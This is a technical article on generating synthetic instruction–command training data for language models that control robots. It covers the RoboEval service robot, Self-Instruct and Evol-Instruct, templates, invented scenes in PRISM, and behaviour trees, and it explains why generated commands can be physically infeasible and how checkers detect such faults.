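# Synthetic training data for language models that control robots: infeasible commands, distribution shift and checking in simulation

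## How language models command robots, and why their training data is machine-made

A language model can turn a typed or spoken request, such as "bring me the stapler from the print room", into commands that a robot's software carries out. Large general models can do this from a description of the robot and a few worked examples. A model small enough to run on the robot's own computer usually does it badly until engineers train it further on examples made for that robot.

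Each example pairs an instruction in ordinary language with the commands that should carry it out. Few people have written such pairs by hand for any one robot, so a larger language model, the generator, writes most of them. The generator works from text alone, and much of its output requires something the robot cannot do. *ROBO-INSTRUCT* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in about half of the programs its generator wrote at the first attempt.

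### Forms of command

The approach goes back to two systems from 2022. SayCan gave a robot a fixed set of skills, which are named actions in its software. For each skill, SayCan combined a language model's rating of how well the skill suited the request with a separate estimate of whether it would work from where the robot stood. The robot then performed the skill with the highest combined rating. Code as Policies had a language model write a Python program that called the robot's skills, so a plan could include loops, conditions and arithmetic.

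A program of skill calls is still a common form of command. The model writes lines such as go_to("kitchen") and pick("mug"), and controllers that engineers built beforehand produce the motion. Mistakes in the program itself involve facts or order, such as naming a room that does not exist, calling pick again while the gripper is full, or asking a question in an empty office. The program contains no coordinates, so you could not tell from its text that the mug is behind the toaster, out of the arm's reach.

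Other systems use a plain list of steps. In LLM-Planner, a system for household tasks, the model outputs a series of sub-goals, such as going to the fridge and opening it, and a lower-level controller turns each feasible one into motion. The same errors of fact and order can occur, and a fixed list has no alternative steps if the fridge is empty. Some planners therefore produce one step at a time and give the model an observation after each one. In *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention*, Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025) show that a small model in such a planner, before any extra training, produced a plan that required a table-top arm to hold two blocks at once.

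Once the model outputs gripper positions or movements, the model itself must get the geometry right. The hand can close beside the cup, hit the shelf or head for a point the arm cannot reach. Some of these errors can be detected with arithmetic alone. In an example from ROBO-INSTRUCT, a gripper can rotate between −π/6 and π/6 radians, and a program turns it by π/6 three times in the same direction. Each turn fits within the range on its own, but together they add up to π/2. The range is only π/3 wide, so the program fails from every starting angle.

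Grasping is harder. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had general models steer a simulated arm with seven numbers per movement, which conventionally stand for a shift in three directions, a rotation about three axes and the opening of the gripper. The best model finished 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. On a subset of ten tasks, adding a cursor that reported which object lay at a chosen point, and how far away it was, raised that model's success rate from 6% to 32%, so much of the difficulty was evidently in locating objects. All of these models predate GPT-6.

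A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm motions. It has no named skills whose conditions a program could check beforehand, and its errors appear as outcomes, such as choosing the wrong object or letting a cup slip. Even then the cause may be unclear, because a missed grasp can come from an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grip or a late movement, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. Such models can also handle only a narrow range of tasks. MolmoAct, which Berman and colleagues used, did well on a standard set of 40 tasks but completed none of three new tasks set in scenes from the same benchmark.

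A generator can produce skill programs and step lists in bulk without a robot because both are text. Most of the machine-made pairs in the following sections take one of these forms.

### The RoboEval robot

The running example is a service robot that moves around a building, looks for things, carries them and talks to people. Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023) defined this robot in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* for their benchmark, RoboEval. The robot has eight functions and can carry one object at a time. The right-hand column of the table lists each function's preconditions, the things that must be true before the robot can perform it.

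| Function | Effect | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| get_current_location() | returns the name of the robot's location | none |
| get_all_rooms() | returns a list of the rooms | none |
| is_in_room(object) | returns whether the object is in the robot's current room | none |
| go_to(location) | moves the robot there | the location exists |
| ask(person, question, options) | puts a question and returns the chosen answer | someone is present; the list of options is not empty |
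| say(message) | speaks the message | none |
| pick(object) | picks the object up | the object is there; the gripper is empty |
| place(object) | puts the object down | the robot is holding it |

Take the request "Bring a towel from the laundry room to every bathroom, then come back and tell me how many you delivered." This program fulfils it:

```
def task_program():
    start = get_current_location()
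    delivered = 0
    for room in get_all_rooms():
        if "bathroom" not in room:
            continue
        go_to("laundry room")
        if not is_in_room("towel"):
            break
        pick("towel")
        go_to(room)
        place("towel")
        delivered = delivered + 1
    go_to(start)
    say("Towels delivered: " + str(delivered))
```

The robot walks back to the laundry room for every towel because it can hold only one. A shorter program that collected all the towels before delivering them would look reasonable as Python and as a plan for a person with two arms, but it would stop at the second pick. Without the check for a towel, the program would work when the laundry room is full but fail when the towels run out. The first line stores the starting point because the robot's software can't carry out "come back" unless the program has recorded where the person was.

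RoboEval runs each program in a symbolic simulator, which tracks facts such as "the towel is in the laundry room" but does not model geometry or forces. It starts the program from several different states of the building, records the robot's actions and checks them against rules about what must happen and in which order. Checking only the final answer would not be enough, because a program asked how many conference rooms lack markers could announce the right number without visiting any of them. The benchmark has 16 tasks, each worded five ways, for a total of 80 requests. Its main score is pass@1, the share of requests that a model's first answer fulfils. A high score is evidence of sound program logic, but it does not show whether the robot's arm can reach the towel.

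### Fine-tuning, and what it copies

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. For a request x and a command text made of the tokens y₁ to y_T (a token is a word or piece of a word), the usual method adjusts the model so as to lower

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which means raising the probability the model gives to each token of the example, given the request and everything before it. It does not take much machinery. Ravichandran and colleagues use a method that adds about 6 million adjustable numbers to a model of 3 billion and leaves the original ones alone.

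Nothing in that formula refers to a robot. If a pair in the training set has the robot pick up three towels at once, the method trains the model to reproduce those three picks just as it would a correct program. The model can learn about grippers and rooms only from the pairs, so their quality matters a great deal.

The standard remedy is rejection sampling. The generator writes a candidate and a checker accepts or rejects it. If it is rejected, the generator tries again, up to some limit. The checker may be a simulator, a written rule, a person or another model. It can remove only the faults it can detect. For example, a symbolic simulator will pass a program that sends the robot's arm through a cupboard door.

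Training pairs can be feasible and still differ from the requests and scenes a model meets in use, a problem called distribution shift. A model trained on a thousand versions of "Go to the kitchen and pick up a mug" may mishandle "grab us a mug, would you". The building or the robot's body may also differ from those in the training data. Gao and colleagues note that one arm can make a motion that another cannot.

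"Grounding" means tying commands to the state of the world, and the literature uses the word for work done at two different stages. The first is when the training data is made: a simulator tests the pairs, and the model learns from those that pass. The second is while the robot is in use. A program does a little of this when it calls is_in_room. Hu and colleagues go further for the RoboEval robot by running each new program in the symbolic simulator before the robot moves, using the rooms they know to exist and random guesses about where people and movable objects are. Checked training data can teach a model that the gripper holds one thing at a time, but only a check while the robot is in use can establish that the laundry room has run out of towels.

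### What general models can do without this training

All this effort would be pointless if a general model could control the robot itself, and in the autumn of 2026 general models came much closer to this. The newest broad test is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from 25 November. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera, in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, the model had five practice episodes, after which it kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

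Results varied sharply between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at the toy piano, the abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, all the models together put five dishes in the rack, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. A test in October had a similar pattern, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. General models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four general models trailed a dedicated one in complex manipulation. In one trial the model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until it was prompted to use the handles.

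Progress is fast enough that these gaps may not last. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index from the robot-model evaluation company Playground, ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2026, the best system could complete a quarter of the benchmarks' tasks in at least four of five attempts. By late November, that share had risen to 43%.

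It is less clear which form of command suits these models best. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, let GPT Astra call a library of ready-made skills on a real G1, which tidied a kitchen it had not seen before. Ready-made motions worked less well on a two-armed robot in Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 25% when it chose among them from text descriptions, and 90% on a harder test when it steered the arms from camera images. The two scores come from different tests by one data vendor, and a poor set of motions would explain the low score just as well as a poor interface would.

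### Why anyone still trains a small model

The main reasons for using a small model now concern where and how the robot has to work. A robot that inspects a remote plant or searches a disaster site may have no connection to a data centre, and so cannot use even the strongest general model hosted there. Ravichandran and colleagues target such places with models that need less than 5 gigabytes of memory. Privacy is a second reason, since a robot in a home or an office would otherwise send what it sees and hears to an outside company.

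Toropov paid about $5 per episode to have GPT-6 Astra steer the arms, which is acceptable for an experiment but much too expensive for fetching a mug. A model that writes one short program per request would cost far less, so the figure is a better guide to the cost of steering from images than to the cost of using skill programs.

How much a model's delay matters also depends on the form of command. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot joint by joint takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A skill program avoids this problem because the model writes it once and fast controllers carry it out. On one request, the ROBO-INSTRUCT model, running locally, took 1.2 seconds to write its program and GPT-4 took 6.8. The wait for GPT-4, an old model, is noticeable but hardly decisive.

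Small models need the extra training. On RoboEval, GPT-4 fulfilled 84% of the requests at the first attempt, while CodeLlama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fulfilled 40% before fine-tuning. One shared set of training pairs can't close that gap for every robot, because robots differ in what they can do. A program written for the eight functions above won't work on a drone or on an arm bolted to a bench. Writing thousands of pairs by hand for every new machine would take too long and cost too much.

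A generator needs little input to start. For the RoboEval robot, Hu and colleagues gave their generator the names and argument types of the eight functions, six requests with correct programs, and an instruction to invent another interesting task. The prompt did not state that the robot can carry only one object, so the generator had to infer this from the six examples.

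## Writing the pairs: templates, free generation and invented scenes

The six example programs in that prompt provide most of the information the generator gets. One has the robot bring boxes to a colleague's office, returning to the storage room after each box. Another has it deliver bed sheets to the bedrooms, again one per trip. A third has it wait in the kitchen until someone appears and agrees to open the fridge, from which a careful reader could infer that the robot can't open doors. But three of the six make the robot pick up an object without checking that it is there, and a generator that imitates them will tend to leave out the check too.

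### From a list of skills to a training set

Hu and colleagues sent the prompt, with its fixed list of skills and seed examples, to Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Each reply contained one new instruction–command pair.

Repeating the prompt thousands of times helps only if the replies differ. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely next token. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and excluded only the least likely tokens, outside the top 95% of the total probability. A lower temperature would probably have produced tidier programs but repeated the same few errands.

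Even so, many requests come out nearly alike. Hu and colleagues compared the requests in pairs with a measure called edit similarity,

s(a, b) = 1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|),

where d(a, b) is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn request a into request b, and |a| is the number of tokens in a. Where s exceeded 0.6, they removed the duplicate. Counting words instead of tokens, "Bring a towel to every bathroom" and "Bring a towel to every bedroom" differ in one word out of six. That makes s about 0.83, so only one of them stays. "Put fresh towels in all the bathrooms" has no word in common with the first request. Its similarity is 0 and it stays, although almost the same program would fulfil both.

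Hu and colleagues then used the same measure to compare the training requests with those in RoboEval and deleted close matches, since a model that had seen a test request in training could answer it from memory. This removes copies and light edits, but a thoroughly reworded benchmark task could still get through, for the same reason as in the fresh towels example.

### Free generation

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, developed this procedure for general language tasks. They began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their lab mates had written. At each step they gave GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and it continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction.

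For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote the input before the output. This order produced lopsided data for classification tasks. For example, when the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore had it choose the label first for classification tasks, then write a matching input. Robot data can be lopsided in the same way if the mug is always where the request says it is.

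A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Other filters removed requests about images, which a text model can't process, and inputs that appeared twice with different outputs. The result was about 52,000 instructions.

One of the researchers then checked 200 of the generated examples by hand. Of these, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had a correct output, and in 54% the instruction, input and output were all sound. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human-written data. Wang and colleagues say this is because most of the faulty examples are partly right or at least have the right format.

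The robot results agree with this up to a point. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama on unchecked Self-Instruct pairs, about half of which had faulty programs, and its success on RoboEval rose from 40% to 55%. Three other models gained between 6 and 12.5 points. A model can learn the names of the functions and the usual structure of a program even from an example that fails partway through. But a robot stops if its program tells it to lift a second box with a full gripper, whereas a half-right summary is still of some use to a reader.

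Evol-Instruct, the method introduced in *WizardLM* (2023), takes existing instructions and makes them harder. For each instruction it chooses one of six rewriting prompts at random. Five of these complicate the instruction:

- add a constraint;
- deepen the question;
- replace general terms with specific ones;
- require more steps of reasoning;
- attach a more complicated input, such as structured data.

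With the remaining prompt, the model writes a new, rarer instruction from the same domain. A rewrite that adds a constraint may lengthen the text by only 10 to 20 words, so that difficulty rises gradually. The model then answers the new instruction.

A rewritten instruction fails if it adds no information, if its answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry", if its answer consists only of punctuation and filler words, or if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt. The original instruction then goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. Four rounds turned 52,000 instructions into 250,000.

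These rules don't test whether a robot can carry out a command. Adding "but skip any bathroom that someone is using" to "Bring a towel to every bathroom" makes the command harder, but the RoboEval robot can still carry it out because is_in_room("person") detects people. Adding "and fold the towels first" looks just as reasonable to a human reader, but the robot has no skill for folding. The "sorry" rule would remove that request only if the generator responded that it could not write the program.

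The rewriting prompts also need to be adapted to each field. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of demanding a faster algorithm, which suits programming tasks but makes little sense in a chat. In its method, a model instead lists ways to complicate an instruction, plans the rewrite, carries it out and reviews the result. For a robot, the reviewing model would need to know the limits of each skill, which aren't in the list of function names.

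In Hu and colleagues' comparison, training on Evol-Instruct data instead of Self-Instruct data gave a small but consistent gain. Each of the four models scored 2.5 points higher, equivalent to two more of RoboEval's 80 requests. Later work has mostly tried to widen the range of instructions further. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists methods in which one model suggests changes and another makes them, methods that work through a taxonomy of topics, and one that needs no seed examples.

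The best argument for free generation is the variety it produces. Hu and colleagues counted 1,060 different objects and 956 different places in 5,000 Self-Instruct pairs for the RoboEval robot, far more than a developer would want to list by hand. But the requests aren't based on any particular building, so when a program picks up a stapler in the print room, the pair doesn't specify whether a stapler is there.

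### Templates

A template is a sentence with gaps, paired with commands that have the same gaps. "Bring the [object] from the [room] to [person]" might go with a fixed sequence of go_to, pick, go_to and place. With 20 objects, 8 rooms and 10 people, this one template produces 1,600 requests. The commands are always well formed because a developer wrote them once and only the names change. But this also means the training set gains 1,600 examples with the same sentence structure and plan.

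*Dynamic-RDMM* (Nasrat, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gets more variety by nesting templates. Requests range from "go to the kitchen" to delivering an item to someone called Kai and then following him until he sits down. The software fills the templates from hand-picked lists of verbs, rooms, objects and names, and applies constraints meant to exclude combinations that make no sense or that the robot could not perform. It covers 23 household tasks and can produce more than 100,000 pairs. Experts verified 1,800 of its pairs.

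Templates also let developers set how difficult the requests are and how often each task appears, which is hard to do by adjusting a prompt. The models that Nasrat and colleagues trained, one of them with only about half a billion parameters, reached an accuracy of about 94% and beat GPT-4o. The models also carried out unfamiliar multi-step commands at RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots.

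That is good evidence that the models cope with noise and real rooms, but weaker evidence that they cope with unfamiliar errands. The competition's own tasks inspired a companion data set described in *RDMM* (2025), so the commands at the competition were probably of a familiar kind, and models trained on templates can fail badly when people use their own words. People annotated all 27,514 examples in the companion set by hand, which gives an idea of the labour that templates save.

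Another option is to keep the commands fixed and vary only the language. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) does this for OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. For each recorded robot motion, a language model received the objects involved and the final state, and wrote many instructions that would fit. People then selected five. The motions are feasible because a robot has already performed them. The language is less convincing; one sample pattern is "To relocate the item, the robot must execute a grasp and place action", which hardly anyone would say to a robot.

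### Invented scenes

A generator can also describe a small scene first and then write tasks for it. Suppose the scene has a laundry room with two towels and a corridor with three bathrooms. If the task is to put a towel in every bathroom, there is one towel too few, and a program that assumes three is definitely wrong. Some researchers settle such questions by attempting the tasks in a physics simulator, but an invented scene needs only a text description.

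Ravichandran and colleagues built their method, PRISM, on this idea. It starts from a planner that already works with a large model, GPT-4o, and trains Llama-3.2-3B to replace GPT-4o. The user supplies the planner, the list of its actions and the format of its observations. PRISM needs no simulator and no description of the place where the robot will work.

GPT-4o first writes a scene, a short description and a list of tasks. For a robot that moves around, the scene is a graph whose nodes are regions and objects. An edge between two regions means the robot can travel between them, and an edge between an object and a region means the object is visible from that region. For a robot at a table, the scene is a list of objects. PRISM checks that the scene has the right format and prompts GPT-4o again if it does not.

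PRISM then hides a random part of the scene. The planner, still running on GPT-4o, is given the rest and chooses an action. PRISM works out from the full scene what the robot would have observed after that action and reports it to the planner, which chooses the next action. In one published example, the scene is a seaside boardwalk and the question is whether a lamppost lights any of the benches. The robot starts at one end, where the planner finds no route to the lamppost. The robot then maps its surroundings, discovers the next stretch of boardwalk, goes there, explores, finds two benches beside the lamppost and answers yes.

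This works because the complete scene is stored, so the observations can't contradict one another. Systems in which a language model makes up the world as it goes need to keep extra records. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) trains small software agents on invented tasks in which a model plays both the user and the tools. It keeps a record of earlier tool calls and their answers so that the answers stay consistent.

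A PRISM run ends when the planner declares the task finished or reaches a maximum number of steps. PRISM discards the runs that reach the limit and fine-tunes the small model on the rest. The loss is the one given earlier, summed over every action in a run, with all previous observations and actions as context. This teaches the small model to revise a plan after new information, which it could not learn from examples that pair one request with one program.

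This procedure doesn't check whether the scene makes sense. In the boardwalk scene, the ocean is a region, and two edges mark it as a place the robot can travel to. The scene passes because its format is correct. The time limit is also a weak check. It removes runs in which the planner keeps repeating a useless action, but runs that end promptly with a wrong answer stay in the training set.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested the trained models in three planners. SPINE directs a wheeled robot and a drone that map and explore real places, and its 45 tasks range from "go to the desk" to "I lost my laptop. Help." In the SayCan tasks, a simulated arm sorts coloured blocks and bowls. LLM-Planner ran on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, in homes that did not appear in its examples. The training sets were small, with 3,200 examples for SPINE, 1,500 for SayCan and 1,000 for LLM-Planner.

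| Planner | Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Llama-3.2-3B with PRISM | GPT-4o | PRISM as a share of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE | 13.5% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 93.8% |
| SayCan tasks | 10.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| LLM-Planner (ALFRED) | 1.8% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 94.2% |

The main claim is that PRISM brings the small model to "over 93%" of GPT-4o's performance. This figure is the lowest value in the last column, and it is a share of GPT-4o's score, not a success rate. The difference hardly matters with SPINE. On ALFRED, matching 94% of GPT-4o's performance is an achievement, but the trained model still fails about 84% of the tasks because GPT-4o fails nearly as many.

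In the SPINE results, GPT-4o and the model trained to copy it both succeeded every time when a task named its target and the robot only had to map a known area. When the robot had to work out what the user wanted and also explore unknown space, GPT-4o succeeded 83.3% of the time and the trained model 75%. The untrained model completed half of the easiest tasks and none of the others.

The trained model, which ran locally, was about as fast as GPT-4o over a wired connection, where GPT-4o averaged 3.6 seconds per query. When Ravichandran and colleagues added a delay typical of satellite internet, GPT-4o's average rose to 4.9 seconds, more than a second slower than the local model.

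The PRISM paper tests which parts of the method matter by retraining the model, first without hiding parts of the scenes and then without discarding the runs that hit the step limit. The full method succeeded in 90.9% of the tasks, compared with 63.6% without hidden scenes and 45.5% without the step-limit check. These apparently large effects come from a test of only 11 tasks, so the percentages stand for 10, 7 and 5 successes.

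Eleven tasks are too few to settle much about which version is better. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if two versions were equally good. For 10 successes against 5 it is about 0.06, and for 10 against 7 about 0.31. All versions faced the same 11 tasks, so they can also be compared task by task, but this adds little. Even if the full method won five tasks and lost none, the probability of a result that one-sided in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, again about 0.06.

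The way the models failed is better evidence. The model trained without the step-limit check kept repeating the same ineffective action, which is the behaviour that the check removes from the data. The model trained without hidden scenes failed on tasks that needed many rounds of planning. At least one of the two steps probably helped, but the size of each effect is unknown.

### Behaviour trees from synthetic data

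Two systems from 2026 use machine-generated data for behaviour trees, a form of command that many robots already use. A behaviour tree has actions and conditions at its leaves, and the nodes above them control the order in which they run. A sequence node runs its children one after another and stops if one fails. A fallback node, also called a selector, tries the next child when one fails. A tree can therefore include an alternative action, such as looking on the shelf when the cup is not on the table.

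In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) started from the commands and wrote the requests last. They took 594 behavior trees from open-source robot projects, 570 of which passed a parser check. GPT-4o-mini wrote three variants of each, and 1,413 trees remained after cleaning. A second round, starting from these, added 3,791. The researchers told the model to leave the actions and conditions unchanged and vary only the structure around them, so the new trees should not contain skills that the robots lack. Finally, GPT-4o-mini described each tree in ordinary language, which gave 5,204 pairs.

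Writing the request after the tree makes it more likely to fit the commands, because the generator has the finished tree as input. The new tree may still not do anything sensible. Izzo and colleagues checked the results with a parser and inspected a sample, and they report that generating more data led to worse trees. Their trained model has only a billion parameters and completed 90% of 52 simulated tasks without an example in its prompt. The seed trees had all run on physical robots, an advantage most projects lack.

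Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) used no real data in *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*. They rendered 10,000 pictures of coloured blocks and cylinders on a table in a physics simulator, which also supplied a list of the objects and their positions. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a request at a high temperature, to vary the wording, and then a tree at a low temperature, to keep the structure regular. A script checked the grammar of every tree and compared the object names with the list, and found two errors in 10,000 trees. A manual check of a sample found no systematic mistakes in the logic, but the team used the simulator only to produce the pictures and positions and did not run the trees.

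The trained model, Pixtral-12B, takes a picture, a request and the list of objects. On 20 new requests with real photographs it succeeded every time, and its trees ran on two makes of robot arm. Twenty tests leave some doubt, since a model that fails one request in seven would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The success rate rose with the number of training pairs, from 10% with 2,000 to 50% with 5,000 and 70% with 8,000. Gemini itself also succeeded every time when its prompt included one example tree, and failed every time without one.

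Filters that look harmless can hurt a model's performance. To save memory, Adami and colleagues trained one version of their model without any pairs longer than 1,200 tokens. Long pairs are mostly complicated tasks, so this version saw little beyond lifting and moving single objects, and it failed all 20 requests. The main model's limit of 4,400 tokens excluded only 130 pairs.

They also looked for requests that the main model could not handle. When asked to swap two cylinders, it tried to put one where the other already stood, although the object list included a temporary place to set things down. When they replaced the gripper with a suction cup, the model used the new skill names correctly but turned on the suction before the arm was near the object. In both cases the model had the names it needed but had seen no example of the procedure.

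When asked to put "the black object on top of the white object" in a scene that had neither, the model wrote a grammatically correct tree for black_cylinder_0 and white_cube_1. This is a hallucinated command, one that names an object, state or skill that does not exist. Adami and colleagues argue that the error is harmless here because the tree checks an object's position before the arm moves, and that check would fail. The training data helps explain the error. Gemini wrote each request from a picture of the objects on the table, so the model had probably never seen a request for something that wasn't there.

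## Why generated commands can be physically infeasible

A command can fail because of what is in the scene, such as when it names a cylinder that isn't there. It can also fail because of an earlier command or the shape of the arm, or because the program does something other than what the user wanted. The table gives a short example of each fault. The programs that rotate a hand or move to coordinates are for a robot arm, and the rest are for the RoboEval robot.

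| Fault | Example | What a checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown skill | `fold("towel")` | the list of skills |
| Wrong type of argument | `pick("apple")`, then `go_to("apple")` | which names stand for objects and which for places |
| Absent object | `go_to("print room")`, then `pick("stapler")` | what is in the print room |
| Violated precondition | `pick("towel")`, then `pick("soap")` | the preconditions and effects of each skill, and what the gripper holds |
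| Limit exceeded by accumulation | `rotate("left_hand", pi/6)`, three times | the permitted range and the running total |
| Unreachable or colliding motion | `move_to(0.7, 0.6, 0.1)` | the dimensions of the arm, and the shape and position of everything near it |
| Runs, but does not do what the user asked | for "Fold the towels": `say("The towels are folded")` | what the request means |

### What it takes to catch each fault

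An unknown skill is the easiest fault to find, because Python stops with an error when it reaches `fold`. To find a wrong argument type, a checker has to remember how earlier lines used the same name. In the apple example, which comes from ROBO-INSTRUCT, the program never declares what "apple" is. Hu and colleagues' checker infers from the first line that it is an object, and so rejects it as a destination in the second. The function accepts only places, which is strict, since a person might well tell a robot to go to the apple.

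The stapler program is correct in some buildings and faulty in others, so a checker without a description of the building can only test it with and without a stapler.

For preconditions, the checker also needs the effects of each skill, because `pick("soap")` fails only if an earlier line has filled the gripper.

A checker can reject three turns of π/6 without knowing the gripper's starting angle, because they exceed the gripper's range from any angle. The checker needs the starting angle to judge two turns, which are possible only from the lower stop, at −π/6.

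A target can also be out of reach even when each of its coordinates is less than the arm's maximum extension. Suppose the arm's base is at (0, 0, 0) and the arm can extend 0.85 metres. The target in `move_to(0.7, 0.6, 0.1)` is √(0.49 + 0.36 + 0.01), or about 0.93 metres, from the base. Collisions are harder to check, because the checker has to compare the shape of the arm with its surroundings at every point along the path. Some of the necessary facts may not be available. Gao and colleagues point out that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

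A command in a skill program can look harmless but be physically infeasible. As an extra test, Hu and colleagues asked their trained model for a program that would check an office for a table, a chair and a monitor, and borrow whatever was missing from a colleague called Jason. The model's program contains `pick("table")`. The RoboEval robot's preconditions don't mention size or weight, so a symbolic simulator would accept a program in which the robot carries a table down the corridor.

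A program that runs but does the wrong thing is not strictly infeasible, but it belongs with infeasible commands because it gets past most checkers and a model still learns from it. Hu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to check for an apple, paired with a program that never checks. To catch this, a checker has to compare the program with the meaning of the request, and people may disagree about whether the two match. For example, Hu and colleagues count one of the trained model's programs as a success even though, if a person named Jason refuses to lend anything, it reports his refusal and then announces "task is completed".

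### Where the faults come from

A generator writes one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. It keeps no explicit record of whether the gripper is full. A good model often gets the state right anyway, because any earlier `pick` command is still in its context, but this isn't guaranteed, and a longer program has more steps where the model can make a mistake. If each step is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a 5-step plan is entirely right about 90% of the time and a 30-step plan about 55%.

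Planning experiments mostly show this effect of length. In *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025), the best model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote valid plans for 85% of the problems that had a solution. The length of the shortest possible plan was the strongest predictor of validity for most of the models, though for several it was not a significant predictor. Training on planning problems doesn't necessarily remove the effect. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a fine-tuned model's plans for Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, were valid 98.5% of the time on problems like those in training but 13.5% of the time on longer ones.

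Commands that involve absent objects have a different cause. Staplers and print rooms often appear together in text, so a program that relies on finding a stapler in a print room reflects a reasonable guess about print rooms in general, even if a particular one has no stapler. An object can also be present but lack a part the task needs. In *RoboGen*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent tasks for a simulated robot and then assemble a scene for each one from a library of 3D objects. One task was to load paper into a printer, but the library's printer had no movable tray.

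Sometimes no program could fulfil the instruction. In *GENSIM*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write tabletop tasks, including the code that sets up each scene and defines its goals. One task was to put blocks into bowls of the same colour and then stack the bowls by size. The bowls could not be stacked in the simulated benchmark, and GPT-4's code left that step out. The prompt required tasks to obey physics, remain feasible and use only the listed objects, but the team's log of common errors still includes objects that don't exist and objects too large to stack.

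Hu and colleagues found that about 15% of their generator's instructions still had no valid program after ten further attempts. Some of these instructions were probably impossible, but the generator may have repeatedly failed to write a valid program for others that were possible.

A generator copies flaws in its seed examples along with the features their author meant it to copy, because it has no way to distinguish them. Three of the RoboEval robot's seeds are missing checks. The bed-sheet example also has a smaller flaw, in that the robot returns to where it started although the request doesn't mention this. The trained model's program for the Jason request is missing a check too. It has the robot ask whether Jason will lend a chair but never check that there is one in his office. GPT-4's program omits the same check, so the seeds may not be the only cause.

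Loops and branches make faults harder to find, because some appear only in certain states of the building. Hu and colleagues describe a toy-collecting program that works roughly like this:

```
for room in ["nursery", "study", "hall"]:
    go_to(room)
    if is_in_room("toy"):
        pick("toy")
        go_to("living room")
        if not is_in_room("toy"):
            place("toy")
```

Suppose the nursery, study and hall each contain a toy and the living room has none. The robot delivers the nursery toy to the living room. It then brings the toy from the study, but the living room now contains a toy, so the program skips `place` and the robot leaves with the second toy still in its gripper. In the hall, it tries to pick up the third toy and the program stops.

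If only two of the rooms had toys, the program would finish without an error and leave the robot holding the second toy. If each room has a toy with probability 1/2, all three rooms have toys in one building out of eight, so a single random test would miss the execution error seven times out of eight.

GPT-4 made this kind of mistake in the Jason task. After the robot delivers the first borrowed item, the program doesn't send it back to Jason's office, so the robot asks Jason its next question in the wrong room. The program works when at most one item is missing.

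Better generators will fix some of this. A model from late 2026 would probably keep better track of a gripper through a loop than Llama 3 or GPT-4 did. But it still couldn't know whether a particular print room has a stapler unless the prompt contains that information.

### Fault rates in generated tasks

The RoboGen researchers inspected 155 generated manipulation tasks by hand. In 6 of them, GPT-4 had split the task into the wrong steps or written a faulty reward function, the formula that scores the robot's attempts during training. Some of these functions referred to undefined variables. Another was meant to reward folding a chair but rewarded unfolding it, because GPT-4 had misread which joint angle corresponded to the folded position.

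The figure of 6 in 155, or about 4%, doesn't include faults in the scenes. A separate check of the same tasks found 13 with faulty scenes, such as the one with the printer. Other scenes were faulty because GPT-4 could not determine whether a joint angle of 0 meant that a door was open or closed, or because the library had no staples that fitted the stapler. Wang, Xian and colleagues don't report how many tasks are in both groups, so between 13 and 19 tasks had some fault, or 8% to 12%.

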